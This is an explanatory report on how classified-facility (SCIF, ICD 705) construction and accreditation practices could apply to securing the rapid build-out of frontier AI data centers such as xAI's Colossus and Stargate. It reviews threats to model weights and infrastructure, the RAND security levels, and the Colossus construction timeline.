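# Classified-facility construction practices and the rapid building of AI data centers

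## What is being built, and why the construction phase matters

A frontier AI data center has enough AI chips to train or run the most capable models. Commercial contractors build these sites quickly. Governments have long had rules for constructing buildings that spies want to get into. In the United States, the best-known example is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for handling certain intelligence secrets. A directive called ICD 705 and its technical specifications set the rules for building and approving SCIFs. Some security researchers now want AI companies to borrow from these rules.

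Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2026, estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich judge that the new data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

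### What the building holds

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the valuable contents of an AI data center. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. Because US export controls aim to keep advanced chips from adversaries, even a small theft has some value to a state.

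Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a rival who wants to reproduce a model from scratch needs the computing power, data and research behind it, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-lead of an industry group on AI security, adds that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training. The defender's one advantage is that frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and they are hard to move out unnoticed. Weights are therefore the asset that secure construction and monitoring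 do most to protect.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a valuable training method may be in code, in documents or in someone's head, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal it. Research code runs on these clusters, so the building matters for protecting research know-how too, but good walls around a data hall do little to protect what engineers know.

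A state might also prefer to sabotage the data center. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a lead could compound quickly, and a rival who is level or slightly behind gains a great deal by slowing the other side down. The sabotage need not be visible, since a cluster that trains slightly worse than it should could waste months before anyone suspected a cause. Automation of AI research on this scale is a forecast, though OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028.

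Cruder attacks have already happened. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators, without damaging the chips. Large clusters are also easy to find. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes tens of thousands of processors in a single building, at a known address, drawing hundreds of megawatts.

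### The stages of a project

For most of its construction, an AI data center contains no secrets such as model weights or research code, and its chips arrive only late. It is also more open than it will be later to crews, deliveries and subcontractors, some of whom the eventual operator may never meet. Construction-phase security means the measures taken between site selection and handover to stop spies or saboteurs from altering the building or its equipment.

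During site selection, the developer picks land, finds power and raises money. There is nothing to tamper with yet, so the risk comes from neighbors and partners. *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's guidance for developers, recommends tracing foreign investors early, because even a minority stake may bring a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information. The choice of land also determines how much room there is for fences and controlled areas around the halls. A company that fills its plot with buildings cannot add these later, and it cannot move a building away from a neighbor that poses a risk.

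**Design.** Architects and engineers produce drawings that show where the cables enter, what each room holds, and which systems share a control network. A hostile person in a design office could do harm just by copying these drawings, and the leak could not be undone. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, recommends that developers share sensitive details only with those who need them and speak to planning officials early to keep those details off public planning portals. A subtle change to the drawings, such as routing a cable through an unguarded area, would look like an ordinary design decision to later reviewers.

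In the shell phase, crews pour the foundations and put up walls, floors and roof. A worker could leave an opening or an unrecorded conduit, or put a device inside a wall. Once the next trade covers the work, an inspector has to cut into the structure to check it. Ducts are a particular concern. NPSA warns that some are large enough for a person to crawl through, and that smaller ones could be used to move material from a secure area to an insecure one without a search at the door.

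**Power and cooling.** Transformers, generators, chillers and pumps arrive, along with the building management system that runs much of this equipment. For this equipment, the supplier matters more than the worker. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich describe attackers tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before anyone installs them. If the alteration is in the firmware, the software built into a device, a visual check on delivery won't find it, and a later update can compromise a clean device. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national AI project built from existing supply chains could embed Chinese trojan horses in its own data centers. It concedes that moving those supply chains home would take years, but does not treat this as a reason to stop building.

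In October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of supermarkets in France and raised the temperatures, forcing the affected stores to throw stock away. Nothing in WilmerHale's account suggests that the attackers got in during installation. But the firm advises data-center owners to check whether redundant systems share a vendor or firmware. A backup chiller with the same flaw as the main one could be compromised in the same attack.

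During fit-out, electricians and installers put in racks, network cabling, cameras and door locks. They also equip the meet-me room, where outside telecom networks connect to the data center's own. NPSA calls this room part of the owner's boundary even though it lies outside the owner's control, and notes that data passing between networks there may be unencrypted. One extra cable among thousands attracts little attention, and the person who ran it was authorized to be there. NPSA's definition of an insider includes contractors and supply-chain partners.

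NPSA separates forcible attack from surreptitious attack, and the distinction explains much of why construction worries security people. Against a forcible attack, the owner tries to delay the intruder until help comes. Delay does not stop a spy who has planted something, because the spy has no need to hurry and succeeds only while nobody notices. Against surreptitious attack, NPSA advises placing barriers, access controls and detection as close to the asset as possible.

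**Chip installation.** Technicians rack the servers as they arrive. An altered or substituted part could enter during delivery or installation, and again whenever someone replaces a failed server. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a Lawfare article about facilities where several companies lease space, reports that short-term local contractors constantly swap servers and that any of them could install a modified component or leave surveillance gear nearby. The chips' own defenses offer limited protection. Nvidia's Blackwell processors can isolate data in memory from other software, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that commercial designs of this sort do not try to resist physical attack. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich add that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which a listener infers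 secrets from electromagnetic or power emissions, and that proprietary designs make it hard for outsiders to check.

During commissioning, engineers run the systems under load, tune the controls and hand the site over. Contractors may still have access after they leave. Outside providers often manage data-center infrastructure, and NPSA warns that attackers will see their connections as a way in. A maintenance account left open on purpose looks the same as one left open by mistake. WilmerHale recommends disabling remote access by default and granting it only with approval, time limits and logging.

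Commissioning also sets the baseline configuration. Operators look for tampering partly by comparing a system's configuration with a known good copy. If someone altered the system before the operator made that copy, the copy will contain the alteration and the comparison will not reveal it.

It is much less certain how often attackers use these openings than that they exist. RAND listed an attack method only if it found evidence of real use or if experts vouched for the method. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical access, supply chains and side channels, the methods that matter most during construction. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 61 percent of surveyed professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024, but that figure measures worry and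 is weak evidence of how often incidents occur.

The case for acting early rests more on how hard flaws are to fix later than on how often attacks occur. An operator can hire guards, change locks and rewrite access rules in a finished building, but it cannot easily wrap a working data hall in a continuous conductive layer or find out what is under the slab. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich say that building in security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and sometimes the only option. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the capabilities that a company cannot retrofit on short notice, so they focused their first draft on items with long lead times.

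### Which attacker

Whether security during construction is worth the effort depends on who is likely to attack the facility. RAND's 2024 scale, now commonly used, defines security levels SL1 to SL5 by the attacker that a system at each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
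| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year |
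| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but SL5 is worded more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attacker's operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Thiergart guessed informally in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but that estimate is now well over a year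 old.

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It does not measure how well a site would survive a sabotaged transformer, so a company could truthfully claim a high level and still have a fragile cooling plant. Thiergart and colleagues kept the SL5 label but widened its aim to cover the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy.

### Three meanings of "government-grade"

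People who call for "government-grade" or "SCIF-grade" data centers may have any of three things in mind.

One is accreditation. The US Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the text of ICD 705, sets uniform physical and technical requirements for every facility that its agencies accredit for this kind of intelligence. A government accrediting official must approve the design and later the use. Building to the requirements is not enough, because a company first needs a government sponsor, usually through a contract, to show that it needs classified information, according to the contractor Adamo Security. An AI company training a commercial model may have no such need. Thiergart and colleagues instead let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager act as the accrediting official, which amounts to building to an applicable part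 of the specification without the government's approval.

"Government-grade" can also refer to the people who do the work. On classified projects, a construction security plan sets out how the builders will protect the site during construction, including who may work there and how inspectors check materials. AI companies cannot get government clearances for ordinary commercial work. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting for people with access to protected models and critical infrastructure. They describe this as the strongest approximation a private company can manage, but leave open whether it is strong enough.

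The last meaning is shielding against leaked signals. TEMPEST is the US government's term for the study and control of unintended signals from equipment that could reveal secrets. RF shielding is conductive material in walls, rooms or racks that blocks radio-frequency signals. Many people assume that every SCIF has it. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, set out to clear up what it described as growing confusion about such requirements. According to Adamo Security, a certified specialist usually decides on countermeasures for each facility. The Navy departed from that process in July 2023 by requiring approved shielding material in all its new and renovated SCIFs. Outside the Navy, an accredited SCIF may have no RF shielding.

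The Defense Department's criteria, *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), cover the construction security plan and TEMPEST countermeasures under separate headings, and a developer can buy one without the other. An unscreened crew could install excellent shielding in a data hall, or a carefully vetted crew could build one with no shielding and no prospect of accreditation.

A campus also doesn't need the same treatment throughout. Thiergart and colleagues use "Red Zone" for the physically hardened area where protected AI information may be processed or stored. They reserve shielded racks for the Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network whose systems have direct access to protected weights. Areas with no network path to protected information fall outside both. A substation holds no weights, so RF shielding there would waste money, although the substation would be an attractive target for sabotage.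 The useful question about any campus is therefore which practices from classified construction its builders should adopt, for which parts of the site, and how much money and time they would take.

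## How a classified facility is built and accredited

Much of the American caution about construction goes back to a failed project, a new US embassy office building in Moscow. Work began in 1979 under an agreement that gave the structural work to Soviet contractors. They cast many of the concrete columns and beams off site, where Americans could not watch. US inspectors later found listening devices inside the structure, and in August 1985 the United States barred the Soviet crews from the site. Technicians could not remove every device without wrecking the building.

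The shell stood unused for years. In 1988 President Reagan recommended tearing it down and rebuilding it. In late 1991 Vadim Bakatin, who then ran the KGB, gave the American ambassador drawings of the bugging system, but American officials could not tell whether they were complete. As a compromise, Congress eventually paid about $240 million for cleared American workers to replace the top two floors with four new ones, using materials shipped from the United States. Staff moved in during 2000 and did their classified work on the new floors.

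The Moscow episode explains why the rules for building SCIFs abroad are so much stricter than the rules at home, though SCIFs themselves are older. In December 1987, while the fate of the Moscow building was still undecided, Congress passed a law requiring a security certification for diplomatic construction projects. That law still applies to SCIFs at US embassies and consulates, where crews cannot start work until the State Department has certified the project.

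### The documents and the people

ICD 705 is a short directive with two supporting standards. ICS 705-01 covers physical and technical requirements, and ICS 705-02 covers accreditation and the sharing of facilities between agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the working details, down to the spacing of screws. The center is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

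The accrediting official approves the concept, the design, the construction security plan and the later use of the facility. The site security manager writes the security plan, controls who enters the site, inspects the work and reports problems. On a large project the accrediting official can make this a full-time job, and on a small one somebody on site may do it alongside other duties. The certified TEMPEST technical authority, a specialist who advises on TEMPEST countermeasures, reviews the drawings.

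### Before anyone signs a contract

Security work should start as soon as an agency decides that it needs a SCIF. The center tells project teams to coordinate with the accrediting official before they design the building, order materials or award contracts. They can submit a pre-construction checklist when they ask for approval of the concept. A team that buys before coordinating may end up with something the official will not accept. Prefabricated rooms carry this risk because manufacturers advertise some of them as built to SCIF standards, and the center warns that these claims may not be accurate.

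The accrediting official and the site security manager then assess the risk by considering an adversary's abilities and intentions, the facility's weaknesses, the likelihood of an attack, and the damage it would cause. Their findings can change the construction requirements. If a standard wall is impractical, for example, the official can approve a "mitigation", which is a non-standard method that verifiably protects at least as well. The high-security combination lock is one of the few items that allow no substitute, because the government relies on its tested properties.

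An agency needs a waiver to exceed the uniform requirements, even when it has good risk-based reasons. Under ODNI's *ICD 705*, the waiver request must set out the mission need and the exact deviations, and the agency must report an approved waiver to the center's director within 30 days. The rule is probably meant to preserve reciprocity. Agencies are supposed to share SCIFs, and a facility accredited without a waiver is open to the others. If each agency added its own requirements, one agency's facilities might not meet another's.

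Site choice depends largely on neighbors and distance. The project team has to find out who else occupies the building and who occupies the buildings next to it. If a country with a strong technical spying capability has a diplomatic mission nearby, the team may need extra countermeasures. The government's threat ratings are classified, and any document that links a rating to a location normally is too, so some designers may never learn why they have to meet a particular requirement.

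Distance and layers of protection can make the building itself simpler. The specification calls this "security in depth", meaning anything that raises the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the SCIF. Examples include a fenced compound with controlled gates and a contractor's compound with its own response force of US persons. If the accrediting official agrees, these layers can reduce the construction requirements and allow guards up to 15 minutes to answer an alarm where they would otherwise have 5. A fenced AI campus with a guarded gate would already have some of these layers.

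The construction security plan is the first document that can halt the project, because the site security manager must write it and the accrediting official must approve it before the agency awards the construction contract. The plan records how builders will protect the drawings, how the site will control access, and what happens if the crew includes foreign workers. On a renovation, it also covers barriers between the crew and people working with secrets. The center suggests identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections, physical barriers and signs listing banned items, but leaves the choice to the project.

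The accrediting official has to approve the final design before SCIF construction starts. This requirement is hard to combine with fast-track construction, where contractors pour foundations while engineers are still drawing the rest of the building. A developer could still build ordinary parts of a campus early, but the secure part would have to wait for finished drawings.

### Building inside the United States

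The chapter on domestic SCIFs does not require construction workers to hold security clearances. The center says that US companies using US citizens *should* design and build the facilities, but US companies may also use "US persons", a category that includes lawful permanent residents and some other protected groups. If non-citizens work on the project, the accrediting official must ensure that the site takes compensating measures and that the plan records them. The chapter also has no equivalent of the overseas rules on buying and shipping materials, although an accrediting official could ask for similar precautions in the plan.

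During construction, the site security manager makes periodic inspections and has three business days to report any violation or departure from the plan to the accrediting official.

The basic wall has three layers of ordinary gypsum board on closely spaced studs, with sound-absorbing fill between them and acoustic sealant along the top and bottom. It must run from the true floor to the true ceiling so that nobody can climb over it above a suspended ceiling. Rooms where people leave secret material out overnight need stronger walls if they have no outer layers of security. Builders can fix steel mesh to the studs every six inches or put half-inch plywood behind the gypsum board. Vaults have eight inches of reinforced concrete or a lining of quarter-inch steel plate.

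In these assemblies, the gypsum board covers the steel mesh and any radio-blocking foil, which goes between the plywood and the board, so an inspector has to check both before the board goes up. The domestic rules call for periodic inspections but do not specify a point at which work must stop for one. A sensible security plan would require the drywall crew to wait until the inspector had signed off. Ducts are easier to check afterwards. Duct openings larger than 96 square inches (roughly 8 by 12 inches) usually need steel bars or grilles, and the builder has to leave an access port so that inspectors can look at the bars later.

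### Building abroad

Outside the United States, the rules require more people to watch the crew and apply to more of the work. Their strictness depends on the State Department's rating of the technical threat in that country and on the building's vulnerability. Category III covers places with a low or medium threat. Category II covers high-threat places where the building has low vulnerability, and Category I covers high-threat or critical-threat places where the building has high vulnerability.

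The table compares the domestic rules with those for foreign sites outside embassies and consulates, such as military bases.

| | Inside the US | Abroad, Category III | Abroad, Categories I and II |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General construction | US companies with US citizens preferred; US persons allowed; others with compensating measures | US citizens and US firms | US citizens and US firms |
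| Finish work | No separate rule | US personnel with SECRET clearance | US personnel with TOP SECRET clearance |
| Specialist surveillance of uncleared workers | If the accrediting official asks for it | From the start of SCIF construction or major utility work | Also during construction of adjacent public or administrative areas |
| Guards | Depends on the security plan | Mandatory | Mandatory |
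| Materials picked at random from general stock without individual inspection | No equivalent rule | Up to 35 percent | Up to 25 percent |

Finish work includes closing up the walls, installing and sealing the wallboard, fitting trim and floorboards, and painting. The workers who do it need clearances because they are the last to see inside the walls. Uncleared workers can do much of the rough work if someone watches them.

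The person watching the work is often a construction surveillance technician, who holds a TOP SECRET clearance and is trained in both surveillance and the building trades. The technician must know what normal work looks like to notice, say, a pipe that connects to nothing. Uncleared crews may install the main utility lines, for example, but technicians must watch the work where the lines enter the secure perimeter and whenever workers fill a trench. A project that uses only TOP SECRET-cleared contractors does not need technicians, but few countries will have enough cleared electricians and plasterers.

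American guards with at least a SECRET clearance, or TOP SECRET at embassies and consulates, control the gates. They screen uncleared workers, vehicles and equipment, and make random checks of the site for banned items. Local guards can help under their supervision. The site security manager keeps a list of every worker, which becomes part of the accreditation file. Uncleared workers provide personal details and, where local law allows, fingerprints. If the accrediting official lets foreign citizens work on the project, the manager checks police and host-government files, and the CIA's records are also checked. If a worker leaves in unusual circumstances, the manager reports it so that the accrediting official can consider whether spying was involved.

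The material rules are meant to stop an adversary from knowing which bag of cement or light fitting will end up in the secret part of the building. Cleared Americans can pick materials at random from general stock, up to the limits in the table. If the site cannot inspect an item, buyers either bring it in by secure shipment or, with approval, choose it at random from local suppliers' shelves. They typically consider three or more suppliers, give no notice, and do not mention what the materials are for. The center also advises them not to keep using the same shop.

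During secure shipment, a courier must keep the container under physical control or in sight for the whole journey, unless it has technical protection that reveals tampering. If the courier loses sight of the goods, the project must treat them as compromised, and builders may not use compromised materials that they cannot inspect. On site, everything goes into a locked storage area controlled by cleared staff. These rules give a supplier or a customs official many ways to delay the job, and a single lost shipment could mean reordering the items from the home country.

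Embassy and consulate projects must also follow the rules of the Overseas Security Policy Board, an interagency body, and where two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. Accrediting officials have more discretion on other projects. On military facilities, for example, they may let foreign firms do general construction or accept other measures in place of surveillance technicians.

Before an agency expands a SCIF overseas into space it has not controlled at the SECRET level, the crew must carry out what the specification calls "maximum demolition" of that space. The crew does this instead of trying to establish that the old walls are free of bugs. In Category I countries, new SCIFs and major renovations also need a technical surveillance countermeasures inspection, a professional search for bugs.

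### Alarms, sound and signals

Every door on the SCIF's perimeter needs an alarm, as do windows within 18 feet of the ground. Emergency exits must be alarmed around the clock and sound a local alarm when opened. The required response time depends on how material is stored when the room is empty. Guards have 15 minutes if everything is in approved safes, and 5 minutes if material is left out, or 15 with security in depth. In 2012 the government dropped an encryption requirement from the alarm specification because no commercial alarm system could meet it.

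The sealant, the staggered joints between wallboard layers and the lined air ducts keep people outside from hearing conversations. An accredited room where nobody discusses secrets can skip many of these features. The TEMPEST authority, who handles signals, has more discretion.

Under the specification, a SCIF that processes information electronically needs RF shielding when the TEMPEST authority directs it. The decision depends on whether signals have faded enough by the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the area around the equipment that the owner controls well enough to stop anyone from listening there. Distance can therefore reduce the need for shielding, and a SCIF in the middle of a large base may have much more inspectable space than one on a single floor of a shared office tower.

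If the building does need shielding, the openings are the hard part. Metal pipes and ducts can carry signals out through an otherwise sound wall. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) describes the usual fixes: insulating breaks in metal pipes, filters on lines, and ducts built as "waveguides beyond cutoff". The last of these is a metal tube too narrow for the radio wave to travel through. For a square tube the cutoff frequency is

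f = c / 2a

where c is the speed of light and a is the tube's width. A tube 1.5 cm wide blocks signals below 10 GHz, although it barely weakens those just under the limit. A tube 1 cm wide has a cutoff of 15 GHz and weakens a 10 GHz signal by about 20 decibels per centimeter of length. Two centimeters would reduce the signal's power ten-thousandfold, or 40 decibels. Air still gets through, but a large vent has to become a honeycomb of small tubes, and the fans have to work harder to push air through it.

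To protect the treatment, the specification also bars electricians from burying power and signal lines in a wall treated for sound or RF. They have to mount the lines on the surface or in a raceway, or the builder has to put up a second wall in front.

### Accreditation and what follows

When construction ends, the accrediting official reviews a package of documents as well as the building. The Fixed Facility Checklist describes the facility and how the crew built it, including how they fastened steel mesh to the studs. A TEMPEST checklist covers signals. If the official is satisfied, the agency accredits the SCIF, and the official enters it in a register that the intelligence agencies share. Abroad, the official can grant interim accreditation after a successful inspection, before all the paperwork arrives.

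At a meeting of NISPPAC, a federal committee that brings security agencies together with their contractors, an industry member complained that accreditation was still taking 12 to 18 months, according to the minutes (NISPPAC, 2026). *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. The two figures cannot describe the same process unless construction takes almost no time. They probably count from different starting points, and neither source breaks down the delay.

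Testing for signal leaks, known as TEMPEST testing, is one source of uncertainty, partly because agencies handle it differently. The CIA told contractors that it would accredit spaces built to its own standards without TEMPEST testing, and that companies did not need to pay for tests themselves, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). In late 2024, a Northrop Grumman representative complained that there was no government-wide policy for implementing ICD 705 and TEMPEST, according to NISPPAC (2024). A company with several government customers may therefore get different answers about whether similar rooms need testing.

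Accreditation is not permanent, and the accrediting official or a designee later inspects and reviews the facility. INSA, an intelligence and national security industry association, reports that agencies began reviewing older accreditations against updated technical standards without clearly explaining the new requirements, which led to significant costs for companies with working, accredited facilities. Spangler and Adler argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that agencies have fallen well short of the directive's own risk management goals, and they urge the intelligence director to stop "vulnerability chasing". Both are industry complaints, but the official minutes record similar ones.

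Since January 2026, contractors doing some less sensitive classified work have been able to approve their own open storage areas if they follow procedures set by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. These areas are not SCIFs, but the arrangement is a precedent for letting a company check its own building against government rules, which is roughly what the SL5 draft proposes for AI developers.

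### Which version is in force

Several trade accounts describe a new ICD 705 that took effect in 2025 and made RF shielding compulsory. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's advice to landlords and contractors, call it the largest update in 15 years. They write that SCIFs must now have shielding built into the walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. According to DAVIS Construction, the shielding must reduce RF signals by at least 40 decibels from 10 kHz to 10 GHz.

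Cushman & Wakefield, writing after a memo of May 4, 2026, say that version 1.5.1 of the technical specification remains the governing baseline and that a revised version is on its way. On May 28, 2025, an ODNI official told the contractors' committee that ODNI was planning to revise all 14 chapters of the specification and was working to bring SCIFs up to current standards. In March 2026, an industry member of the committee still expected a revised ICS 705-01 that quarter.

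Version 1.5.1, dated July 26, 2021, changed only the chapter on staff from partner countries, so the construction rules are those of version 1.5, which the center issued in March 2020. They set no general decibel figure for SCIF walls and leave the decision on RF protection to the TEMPEST authority. On this evidence, no 2025 revision was finished, so there is no date on which mandatory shielding took effect across the government.

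In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs, and the similar facilities used for special access programs, to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area*. This was a large change for owners of older facilities, who might have to rebuild rooms that an agency had already approved. Stolley and colleagues also report that contractors had to prepare compliance plans by the end of 2025. The deadline applied to existing rules, but a landlord with an old SCIF could easily have taken them for new ones, which may be how the confusion began.

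The May 2026 memo withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield interprets this as also removing the common 2028 timeline and leaving individual programs and sponsors to set their own expectations. The firm advises owners not to wait. It makes money from property projects, so it has an interest in giving that advice, but its account of the version in force matches the committee's minutes.

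Shielding is becoming more common. According to NAVFAC (2024), the Navy's construction command, the Navy's shielding requirement for new SCIFs dates from a directive of January 30, 2023, and a letter of April 25, 2024 set the technical requirements. In March 2026, industry members complained that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to label every scenario "high risk". If the tool goes into use unchanged, the TEMPEST authority could use its discretion to require shielding nearly everywhere, even without a new rule. A data center contract that includes "build to ICD 705" should also specify the version and who decides on shielding.

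Part of the confusion comes from a second document, NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency standard for RF-shielded enclosures. According to In Compliance Magazine, designers often work from both this standard and the ICD 705 specification. A room may have to meet only one of them.

### Rules for rooms, and halls full of chips

The specification's stated aims are to protect secrets from leaked signals, accidental viewing and unauthorized disclosure, and to detect unauthorized entry. Much of it is about people talking and reading, including screens that face a doorway, papers left on a desk and conversations that carry through a wall. One chapter defines three kinds of restricted area inside a SCIF, according to whether staff may view, discuss or store material there. Most SCIFs look like ordinary offices with odd locks and no phones, as the Security Industry Association describes them.

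A SCIF can be much bigger than that. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* describes SCIFs ranging from the size of a shipping container to an entire building, and includes data centers in its definition. An agency could therefore, in principle, accredit a large hall of computers, but several of the rules would be awkward to apply to a frontier AI data center.

The specification calls for as few holes in the perimeter as possible, but an AI data hall needs many for coolant pipes, air ducts, power and fiber. Installing steel bars in the ducts would be a minor problem. Shielding would be harder, because every duct would need a honeycomb vent and every power line would need a filter large enough for its load. The specification also recommends that electrical utilities enter at a single point, while data center engineers usually bring power in by separate routes so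 that one fault cannot shut everything down. An accrediting official could allow two entrances, but would have to be persuaded each time.

Nobody needs to discuss secrets in a data hall, so the owner could designate it as a non-discussion area and drop the acoustic requirements, which would remove a good deal of careful wall construction. But the acoustic rules are almost perfectly suited to offices where researchers talk about training methods.

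Model weights stay on running machines day and night, which looks more like open storage than like papers locked in a safe. The stricter rules for open storage therefore seem the natural fit. They require tougher walls, and a 5-minute response unless the campus has security in depth.

Electronic devices are another difficulty. A SCIF can keep phones and laptops outside because most people in it use equipment that stays there. Data center technicians bring diagnostic laptops and replacement parts into the hall all the time, so an operator would need its own approved equipment and a way to check what comes in.

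The specification covers sabotage only briefly. Its chapter on telecommunications spends less than a page on building-management systems, which run the cooling and power. That is reasonable for an office, where a broken chiller causes only temporary discomfort. In an AI data center, cooling is an obvious target, and a SCIF-style wall around the chips would not protect a pump outside it.

Practices for managing construction transfer most easily to data centers because they depend little on what the room is for. A developer could appoint a site security manager, approve a security plan before awarding contracts, keep a list of workers, inspect walls before closing them and store sensitive parts under guard. None of these steps requires RF shielding or government permission. The difficulty is scale, because the overseas rules tie the number of surveillance technicians to the size of the project,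 and a data center could need more of them than any company could find.

The center has adapted its rules to unusual structures. For SCIFs on aircraft, the rules set no special physical construction standards and concentrate on who controls the plane and what happens after an emergency landing. On ships, builders use standard bulkheads and marine doors. There is no such chapter for data halls, so a private developer who wants to follow ICD 705 has to decide which parts apply, as the SL5 standard does.

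## How Colossus and the Stargate campuses are built, and what is known of their security

Under ICD 705, an official approves the final drawings before anyone builds the secure part of a facility. Two of the best-known AI projects in the United States have gone up on much tighter schedules. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, put its Colossus cluster inside an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building Stargate, a $500 billion program of new campuses. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, engineers had two weeks to produce a structural design that a steel mill could work from.

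### The 122 days of Colossus

Musk wrote in a post on September 2, 2024, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, that xAI had brought a training cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online that weekend and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days". He did not say what he counted as the start. Counting back 122 days from Sunday, September 1 gives May 2, 2024.

The project was older than that. Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal* reports that the head of the Greater Memphis Chamber pitched the city to Musk on a video call on March 10, and xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* also dates the company's arrival to that month. The public learned of the plan on June 5 from the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024), which listed approvals still pending from the Tennessee Valley Authority and a local development agency. If Musk's count is right, xAI had started about a month before that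 announcement, without those approvals.

The answer to "how long did it take?" therefore depends on which dates one picks.

| From | To | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First video call, March 10, 2024 | Cluster online, about September 1, 2024 | 175 |
| Musk's unstated starting point, about May 2, 2024 | Cluster online, about September 1, 2024 | 122 |
| Public announcement, June 5, 2024 | Cluster online, about September 1, 2024 | 88 |
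| Musk's unstated starting point, about May 2, 2024 | Phase I fully operational on grid power, May 1, 2025 | 364 |

According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), xAI relied on temporary gas turbines at Colossus until May 1, 2025, when a new substation connected the site to 150 megawatts of grid power. The chamber did not describe Phase I as having reached "full operational capability" until then.

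NVIDIA, which worked on the project, also says that the facility and the computer together took 122 days to build, and that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training can begin on part of a cluster, so the 19 days may not cover the installation of all 100,000 chips.

xAI leased a former Electrolux plant for Colossus, with 785,000 square feet of space, about 13 football fields, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). The plant came with air conditioning, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the cluster as built "from scratch", which may be true of the computer but not of the building.

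So 122 days is a believable time for fitting out a factory and starting a cluster on temporary power, but it is not how long xAI needed to build a data center. The figure comes from Musk and a supplier with an interest in the story, but the independent dates fit it. In June, The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) cited an unnamed source who said the project could finish 8 to 12 months ahead of an earlier target of August 2025, and it did. xAI writes in *Our gigafactory* that others had told it to expect 24 months. xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

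The power supply limited the pace of work on Colossus more than construction of the building did. By September 2024 the local utility had approved 50 megawatts, and xAI was waiting for the Tennessee Valley Authority to decide on another 100. In the meantime, at least 18 portable gas generators stood beside the factory. The county health department told reporters that it regulated such generators only after they had been in one place for 364 days, and the Environmental Protection Agency had not issued an air permit for them either.

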